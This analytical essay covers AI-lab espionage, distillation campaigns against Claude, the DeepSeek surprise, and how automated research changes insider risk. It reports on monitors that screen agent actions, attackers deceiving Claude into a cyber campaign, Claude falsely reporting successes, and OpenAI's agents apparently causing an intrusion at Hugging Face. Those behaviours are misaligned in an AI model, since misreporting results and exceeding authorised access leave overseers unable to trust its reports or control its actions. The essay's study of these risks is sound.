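An outsider would expect to hear of one intrusion in either case, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart by hearing of one. Hearing of none would be only slightly more informative. If 5 percent of successful intrusions became public, there would still be about an even chance that the public had heard of none after 13 of them (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51).

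The public probably hears of only a small share of breaches. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI kept even its breach by a supposed private hacker quiet for over a year, and Google's monitoring missed most of Linwei Ding's uploads. The study RAND cites for its claim that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years measures how long software flaws stay unknown, and an intruder can be caught long before the flaw that let them in is discovered.

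None of this shows that there are many hidden intrusions. Multiplying zero known cases by a correction factor still gives zero, so any estimate has to be based on something other than the count of known cases.

Waiting for a rival to release a copy is a poor way to detect theft. Edouard Harris recounted that a security official at one laboratory was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. Suppose that a theft would lead to a recognisable Chinese model within a year 30 percent of the time, and that one would appear 10 percent of the time without any theft. If the official initially put the chance of a theft at 50 percent, a year with no such model should lower it only to 44 percent. If the thieves took only status information, they could not build a copy from it, and the test would be useless.

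Staged attacks give better evidence, because the laboratory knows how many there were. Suppose a hired team breaks in 20 times and the security staff notice five, a quarter of the total. If the staff also found two real intrusions over the same period, the best estimate of the number of real intrusions is eight. That estimate is too low if foreign intelligence services are stealthier than the hired team, which seems likely.

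A laboratory could also thoroughly search a random sample of its computers. If it checked 300 of 3,000 machines and found no spyware, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent, or 30 machines, were infected. If the search detects only half of all spyware, that limit rises to 60 machines. This result would be far more informative than a year without a detected breach. However, a single infected laptop may be enough for a spy to read the company's messages, and searching laptops would not identify an employee who leaks information.

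A laboratory could catch people who leak by giving different groups slightly different false details, such as a codename or a test score. If one version turned up abroad, the laboratory would know which group it came from. RAND recommends a similar method for computers, using decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. An opened decoy is strong evidence of an intruder, but a careful spy may leave the decoys untouched.

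The most direct evidence would come from the rival state, through a defector, an archive or an intercepted report. If American intelligence found an accurate Chinese assessment of a model that its developer had never announced, it would have strong evidence that the model was no longer secret. Harris and Harris recommend that the government regularly tell the laboratories what it knows about such threats, though it may hold back its best evidence to protect its sources.

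## Released models and papers: what a rival sees without a spy

A state does not need a spy to study an AI model that is on sale. It can ask the model questions and, with enough answers, train its own model on them. American companies say that Chinese developers have put many millions of questions to their models for this purpose. The American government has struggled to use open information about China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published most of its main methods by the end of 2024, but the model it released in January 2025 still surprised American officials.

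### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models, to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The quarrel is over doing it to another company's model without permission, which usually goes like this:

1. The developer picks a skill that the student lacks, such as repairing faulty code, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it.
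2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It discards the bad answers. With code, it can run each program and keep the ones that work.
4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting the student's weights until the teacher's answers become more probable.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For an answer of n words, the loss is

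−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first word, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. A word that the student thought 10 percent likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and one that it thought 90 percent likely adds only 0.1. The developer needs the text of the answers to calculate this, but not the teacher's weights or training methods.

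A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. The student tries a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that the teacher grades higher.

A small set of one model's answers can help train another. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* gives this example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters found that this technique, called distillation, had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers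 waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What Anthropic says gave it away |
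|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, and timing that matched its public product plans |

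Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. The average account had about 700 exchanges, which a busy customer could reach. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The US government made the same accusation on April 23. In a memorandum to agency heads, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, but he announced no sanctions. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he also conceded that the resulting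 models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as the original three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports the agencies' view that the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic published new figures the same month, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises. They cover periods of different lengths, so the daily rate is the fairer comparison:

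| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

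In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that is right, the safeguards will greatly slow distillation, but 1 percent of Alibaba's earlier traffic would still be 16,000 exchanges a day, three times as many as the Shanghai team used in total. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models.

### What the accused and the sceptics say

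China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told American officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific, according to the Reuters report.

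When Anthropic singled out Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026) report his comments in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* and say Alibaba had not responded to their questions.

The technique is ordinary, as the Chinese side says, and Reuters notes that it is not illegal, but the companies are also accused of using thousands of false accounts to get round a ban. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

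The bigger uncertainty is how much distillation helped. Anthropic claims that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has long supported export controls on chips and used the accusation to argue for them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls for tough sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, yet admits that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any of them.

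A count of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, which may have little to do with how much it gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same student model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies can do that with their own models.

### A model that outsiders can't query

Distillation can erode a lead in released models, but it reveals nothing directly about models a laboratory is holding back. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos the day after the company published its distillation accusation. Another 13 million prompts from MiniMax to Claude that month would not have reached Mythos.

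A rival can start copying a model's skills almost as soon as the model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a rival needed, say, three months to distil a useful skill from a model and train its own, an owner that released the model as soon as it was ready would keep its lead in that skill for three months. If the owner first used the model internally for six months, the lead would last nine, unless the rival found another way to catch up.

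Fear of distillation therefore gives laboratories a reason to keep their best models private, which would make covert leads more common. American policy may have the same effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that laboratories may now hesitate to show off their most capable models for fear of more intervention.

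Laboratories distil their own large models into small ones, so a surprisingly good small model may have been distilled from a larger, unreleased one. A rival can measure how good the small model is, but can't easily tell whether a hidden larger model or better training data explains it.

Distillation can also reveal the secrets of the company doing it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it knew that a new Chinese model was coming and which skills MiniMax was trying to improve, without a source in the company. A careful distiller could hide its priorities by mixing in irrelevant questions, but it would have to pay for answers it doesn't want.

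A system's actions can also reveal it to outsiders while a laboratory is still testing it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its computers. Four days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Hugging Face had therefore seen the effects of OpenAI's internal work before OpenAI recognised them, although it did not yet know whose work it was.

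### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and claimed R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said America's intelligence community was "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025).

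DeepSeek had hardly been hiding. A reader of Chinese newspapers and technical papers could have followed most of its progress:

| Date | What was public |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Admiring profiles in the Chinese press, which described DeepSeek's aim of building AI with general human abilities |
| February 2024 | The *DeepSeekMath* paper, with the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1 |
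| May 2024 | The *DeepSeek-V2* paper and model, with a design that made training and running large models much cheaper |
| November 2024 | A preview of a reasoning model, which DeepSeek said matched an early version of o1 on mathematics tests |
| December 2024 | The V3 model, on which DeepSeek built R1, and a technical report on how it trained V3 |

According to the V3 report, DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Many commentators took this for the whole cost of building the model, although the report said plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

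*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times and that some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Yet senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

Investors were slow to react too, though they could read the same documents as any intelligence analyst and had far more money at stake. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on January 27, a week after R1 came out and a month after the V3 report.

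### Was it collection or interpretation that failed?

The policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, but that its impact still surprised Washington. The government had no independent analysis, so its first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. If he is right, the government's main failure was in interpreting information that was already available.

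An account from OpenAI supports him. Before the company released its first reasoning model in 2024, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's government relations, described these conversations at a conference in June 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported her remarks. The estimate was roughly right, but OpenAI had expected another American company to catch up, not a Chinese one.

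Washington was also slow to check what R1 could do. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that on January 29 Warner was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", and that someone had suggested to him that China might be lying. R1 had been public for nine days by then, and anyone with suitable computers could download and test it. The claim about cost was much harder to check, because nobody outside the company could see its chips or its failed experiments.

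So collection probably failed to some degree as well. An analyst could not have learned from published papers how many chips DeepSeek owned, whether it had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, or how good R1 was before its release. A source inside the company might have known. What American agencies knew before January is classified, so they may even have had such a source. The surprise would have been the same if officials had ignored an accurate warning or never read it.

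The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they were, because newspapers also printed flattering profiles of many Chinese AI start-ups that came to nothing. An agency could have run every new Chinese model through the same set of hard problems each month instead of guessing which profiles to believe. This takes a few engineers and some rented computers.

Fist compares the episode with Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained a more advanced Chinese-made chip than Washington had expected. Huawei announced the phone without explaining the chip, and engineers outside China identified it by taking a phone apart. Huawei's chip was closer to a covert lead than anything DeepSeek did, and it too became clear only once the product was on sale.

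DeepSeek, by contrast, was catching up with a model that OpenAI had already released, and it published its results quickly because it wanted attention. A laboratory hiding a lead would publish no such results, so the case probably understates how hard a covert lead would be to find. On the other hand, American intelligence had been concentrating on traditional military threats, according to criticism in The Cipher Brief, and a Chinese AI laboratory now gets much more scrutiny than DeepSeek did in 2024.

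The surprises have continued despite increased attention. In mid-2026, officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American frontier, and faster, than intelligence agencies expected. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, added that China might well have private models that are "really, really good". He offered no evidence, but no one can rule it out by studying released models.

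Distillation makes Chinese releases harder to interpret as well. If a new model is good because it was trained on Claude's outputs, its scores overstate what its makers could do alone, and an analyst who trusts those scores may raise a false alarm about Chinese research. But if the analyst wrongly attributes all of the model's ability to copying, they will miss any real Chinese advance.

### What both governments have done since

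The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, tells the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers chips, data, models and their uses, as well as other countries' AI policies. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies. The memorandum sets no deadline for the collection order and promises a classified annex, so the public may never learn how well the order works.

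Other parts of the memorandum could help with interpretation. Agencies have 120 days to speed up their purchase of the most advanced AI models, and analysts who use the best American models every day will be better judges of a Chinese one. Agencies must also form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect American models, including from distillation. It is unclear whether analysts can also use these contacts to ask what a foreign paper means. The Cipher Brief complained in 2025 that an intelligence analyst who wanted to consult an American company had to go through onerous reviews because the agencies treated the conversation as intelligence collection.

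China has tried to reveal less by keeping its AI experts at home. In 2025 it told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some top staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely on people at private ones.

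China tightened its travel rules again in September. Since September 15, it has been able to stop people from leaving if it suspects them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security", a phrase that *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes from the state-run China Daily. Later that month, officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). It was unclear how many families this covered, and officials planned to add more people over time.

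These limits are weak evidence that China is hiding an AI lead, because Beijing has also been worried about foreign companies poaching its engineers. That worry has grown since Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal. The limits apply to people, and Chinese companies have kept releasing powerful models for anyone to download. American analysts can test those models on their own computers without leaving a trace in China, whereas a Chinese engineer who questions Claude leaves a record with Anthropic.

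The limits will still make spying harder. A foreign intelligence service can approach an engineer far more safely at a conference in Singapore than in Hangzhou, and an engineer who travels abroad with family can defect without leaving them behind. Some engineers may respond by emigrating early in their careers, before anyone considers them important, and they would know few secrets. Others may resent the restrictions enough to talk.

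Chinese officials decide whom to restrict based more on how important they judge a person's work to be than on rank or employer. The resulting list would be worth stealing, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from it whom to approach and whose work Beijing valued most.

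## Automated research: whether it makes espionage harder or easier

Stealing a list of China's most valuable engineers would be useful only while engineers do the most valuable work. At the leading American laboratories, AI systems now write most of the code and carry out some of the research. A laboratory that relies on AI systems may need to trust fewer people with its secrets, but it also gives foreign intelligence services new ways to steal them.

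### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

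Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.) None of the work reached AL5. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a typical AL4 task. After a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did.

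OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of the agents' output. The table adds figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and, in the last row, from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

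| Measure, all from 2026 | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of new code at Anthropic, May | Over 80% | Company records |
| New code per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Company records |
| Output of Anthropic research staff with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, March | 4 times | Median answer in a poll of 130 people |
| Anthropic research that Claude leads, August | 26% | Slack messages and other work records |
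| OpenAI agents' working time for each day of human work, mid-August | 3.1 days | Running time of the agents |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human intervention | Over half | An AI classifier's reading of work sessions |
| Multi-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone, November | 46% | OpenAI's own claim |

The developers took all these measurements themselves. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

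METR published better evidence on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

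METR's experience suggests that a spy might not be able to establish much. Its researchers were allowed to ask questions, had scores for unreleased models, and were dealing with a company that wanted to cooperate. They still disagreed with each other, and METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A single source who had seen only part of that evidence, and had to report it from memory, would usually do worse.

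People who relied on released models did worse too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration shows clearly only when the unreleased models are included. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic wasn't hiding the acceleration completely, because six weeks earlier it had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

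### Fewer people to recruit

Anthropic thinks that if AI keeps making development more efficient, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A laboratory that small would have far fewer potential spies.

Suppose that everyone who knows about a secret model has the same probability, p, of passing information to a foreign service within a year. If people act independently, the probability that none of n people does so is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one source is

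1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the real value of p. The table uses two invented ones.

| People who know | Period | p = 1 in 500 a year | p = 1 in 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One year | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | One year | 9.5% | 64% |
| 50 | Three months | 2.5% | 22% |

If p stays at 1 in 500, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 makes a source much less likely, and less likely still if the secret has to last only three months. But p might rise, because a foreign service that had spread its effort over 1,000 people could now concentrate on 50, learning about their debts, families and grievances. If p rose to 1 in 50, the chance of a source within a year would fall only from 86 to 64 percent.

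People may not act independently either. Suppose there is an even chance that the service has no safe way to approach anyone at the laboratory, and that otherwise each person has a 1 in 250 chance of helping it. The average is still 1 in 500, but the chance of a source among 1,000 people falls from 86 to 49 percent. Among 50 people it barely changes, at 9.1 percent. Reducing the group from 1,000 people to 50 then lowers the chance of a source about fivefold instead of ninefold.

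The physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar model in 2016 to argue that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not have stayed secret. He estimated leak rates from three secrets that had come out, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. The rates ranged from about four to about 250 leaks per million people a year. The formula above gives a group of 1,000 people a 0.4 percent chance of a leak within a year at the lowest rate and a 22 percent chance at the highest.

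Critics objected that Grimes had used only exposed secrets and had to guess how many people knew each one. His rates also measure exposure to the public. Someone who would never talk to a newspaper might sell information to a government, and a whistleblower might do the opposite, so p for espionage could be higher or lower than his figures.

Automation has so far shown little sign of reducing the number of people who know about a lab's AI progress. In March, Mythos Preview's first full month of internal use, 130 people answered Anthropic's poll about the model.

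Oversight also adds people with access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its internal risk teams. If 20 evaluators joined the 50 people in the example, the chance of at least one source would rise from 9.5 to 13 percent at p = 1 in 500. Unlike spies, the evaluators could also tell governments about a lead openly.

### What the remaining insiders would know

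A laboratory can limit the information each AI agent has more easily than it can limit what each person knows. It can give an agent only the files its task requires and close the session afterwards, whereas a human researcher who works on one piece of a project wonders about the rest and asks colleagues. Dividing up secrets this way might slow research less than keeping people in separate buildings.

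Anthropic has connected its agents rather than separating them. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to 吕, they have lasting identities, delegate tasks to each other through a shared messaging system and correct each other's mistakes. Separating them would reduce that cooperation.

Staff at AI companies may be talking to each other less. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also declined. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes the old workplace as "a gift economy of small favors", in which people asked each other for help with a script. People who help a colleague also learn what that colleague is working on. An insider who takes such questions to an AI agent instead has fewer chances to overhear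 something important.

Some people are also losing track of their own work. Another Anthropic employee recalled days when everything broke, saying "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Such a source could still report that the new model is very good, but could not explain a method that agents had developed. Automation may therefore protect a lab's algorithmic secrets better than it protects information about how good its models are.

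This protection is weak if the insider can question an agent that has access to the project's records, because the agent could summarise months of work in plain language for someone who took no part in it. The laboratory would have to restrict what its agents explain, and to whom, as carefully as it restricts access to its files.

AI can also monitor staff. At Google, employees uploaded too much data for people to inspect, and Linwei Ding's copying went unnoticed. An AI monitor could read every transfer and compare it with the employee's job. Anthropic already checks its AI agents this way. One monitor screens every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a human reviewer.

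Suppose a laboratory used a similar system to monitor 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and each year it flagged 80 percent of the spies and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 22 people a year, including one or two spies. Investigators could look into 22 people properly, so even an imperfect monitor would be useful. If it flagged 10 percent of innocent staff, investigators would have about 200 cases and would probably start to dismiss them.

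Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, gives reasons for caution about using AI to monitor insiders. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the FBI, and the bureau caught him only after obtaining evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means. Insiders who understand how their employer checks on them can change what it sees. An AI monitor would also miss conversations away from work, such as those over dinner.

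*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) recommends federal vetting, security clearances and insider-threat training for people who work on the most dangerous models. A laboratory could do this more thoroughly for 50 people than for 1,000. Arnold also mentions an attack that recovers the design of a small AI model from the electricity its hardware uses. Cutting staff would not stop such an attack, because it needs no source inside the laboratory.

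### Agents as insiders

An agent that runs experiments needs access to code, data and results, much like an employee. Graves therefore argues that intelligence agencies should treat AI agents as trusted insiders who need regular checks. The argument also applies to laboratories. An agent has no debts or ideology to exploit, but it can make mistakes, follow misleading instructions or use its access in unauthorised ways. In simulated tests of 16 leading models from several developers, models leaked confidential information in some set-ups.

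Suppose a deception has a one in a million chance of working on any given agent within a year. If the chances were independent, the formula for human sources would give a 3 percent chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would be deceived. But agents often run on copies of the same model, so a deception that works on one could work on thousands. An attacker who found such a deception would be in a far stronger position than a recruiter who had won over one employee.

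Copying also helps the defenders. They can pause an agent, copy it and try the same deception on the copies a thousand times, none of which they can do with an employee. Graves notes that researchers can also partly translate a model's internal activity into words and compare the result with the model's description of what it is doing. In safety tests, this has exposed differences that researchers would have missed by reading only the answers. Once a laboratory finds a weakness, it can correct it in every copy.

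Agents also leave more for a spy to read than people do, because they pass work to each other in writing, while people keep much of what they know in their heads. Anthropic analysed over a billion agent decisions in August. If each left a record of 100 bytes, the month's records would fill over 100 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A spy interested only in the size of a lead would need much less, perhaps one weekly summary of results.

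Anthropic built its automation index by examining Slack messages and other internal documents, so an intruder who could read them could have made a similar estimate before the company published its own. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 could read only what employees chose to discuss on a forum. A complete record of what AI agents did would be more useful to an intruder, who could have another AI search it.

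Deleting the records would make them harder to steal, but the laboratory needs them to look for misbehaviour that develops slowly or involves several agents. It could instead keep them on a separate network and let only a few people search them. This would also help against spies, but it would make work harder for researchers who need to know what an agent did last month.

### More code and unhappier staff

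More code gives attackers more places to look for flaws. If the number of flaws per line stayed the same, eight times as much new code would contain eight times as many flaws. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If it caught the same share of security flaws, more than five times as many flaws as before would still get through.

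The real increase is probably smaller. Much of the extra code may never touch anything sensitive, and some of it removes old errors. In April, Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026.

Automation may also make some staff more willing to talk. One Anthropic employee described days when it seemed that "nothing I do matters". Others are frightened of what they are building. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

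Coxon went public, and nothing suggests he dealt with a foreign government. But the defector who exposed Biopreparat volunteered, and someone who believes a secret project could kill everyone might likewise tell whichever government seemed most likely to stop it. If a small group contains several such people, the table's 1 in 50 column is more realistic than its 1 in 500 column.

### Break-ins run by AI

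In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and set up a system that divided the attacks into smaller tasks. They persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

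Claude also falsely reported some successes, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any were AI laboratories. Anthropic itself estimated Claude's share, and published few technical details that others could use to check the estimate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the same ability on simulated company networks. In one test, a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore measures whether a model can carry out a long attack, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could spy on a well-defended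 laboratory for months.

AI could help a foreign service most by letting the same staff attempt more break-ins. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of at least one success to 18 percent. Defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2 percent to bring the overall chance back to 2 percent.

AI may help defenders do that. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, the limit on cyber defence has shifted from finding flaws to repairing them fast enough. Repairs are slow when thousands of organisations have to install them, but a laboratory can repair its own systems much sooner.

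A laboratory with a covert lead in cyber skills can also use its model to search its own network for weaknesses before any rival has an equally good model. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before a release to let defenders find and fix weaknesses. If the laboratory does this well, it helps protect its lead. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model before the flaws are fixed, because the thief can then find them too.

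### What speed does to a late report

An accurate report is less useful when its subject is changing quickly. If a laboratory's research runs at three times the old pace, a report that arrives three months late misses what would once have been nine months of progress. A rival still working at the old pace makes three months of progress in that time, so the gap grows by six months of work at the old pace.

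| Laboratory's pace, compared with the old one | Progress during a three-month delay, at the old pace | Growth of the gap over a rival at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | None |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 5.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 27 months |

The last row is far beyond anything METR found. The delay would hide 4.5 months of progress at the low end of METR's confidence interval (1.5 times) and 8.4 months at the high end (2.8 times).

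Intelligence about AI progress can be out of date by the time it reaches a head of government. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. METR used the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for them. If a source had described Model 2 in mid-July and the report had taken three months to reach a head of government, it would have arrived in mid-October. By then Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and probably Model 4, so the report would have accurately described a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

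AI can speed up staff's work more than it speeds up progress, because staff still have to wait for chips and experiments. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A spy who heard this and reported that progress was 12 times as fast would have given a figure more than six times METR's own estimate.

Even specialists find it difficult to convert a gain in staff productivity into a gain in overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it was seeing. A foreign analyst who knew exactly how much faster the staff worked could still badly misjudge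 the lead.

An intelligence service could shorten the delay by passing urgent reports straight to senior officials, but it would have less time to check them. It also could not rely on seeing a secret model's effects in the outside world, because a laboratory might use the model only to build better models.

### Detection and theft may move apart

When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it tried to reveal its rate of progress without helping other developers speed up. The public learned that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic withheld the explanation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that sharing the causes risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder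 to check.

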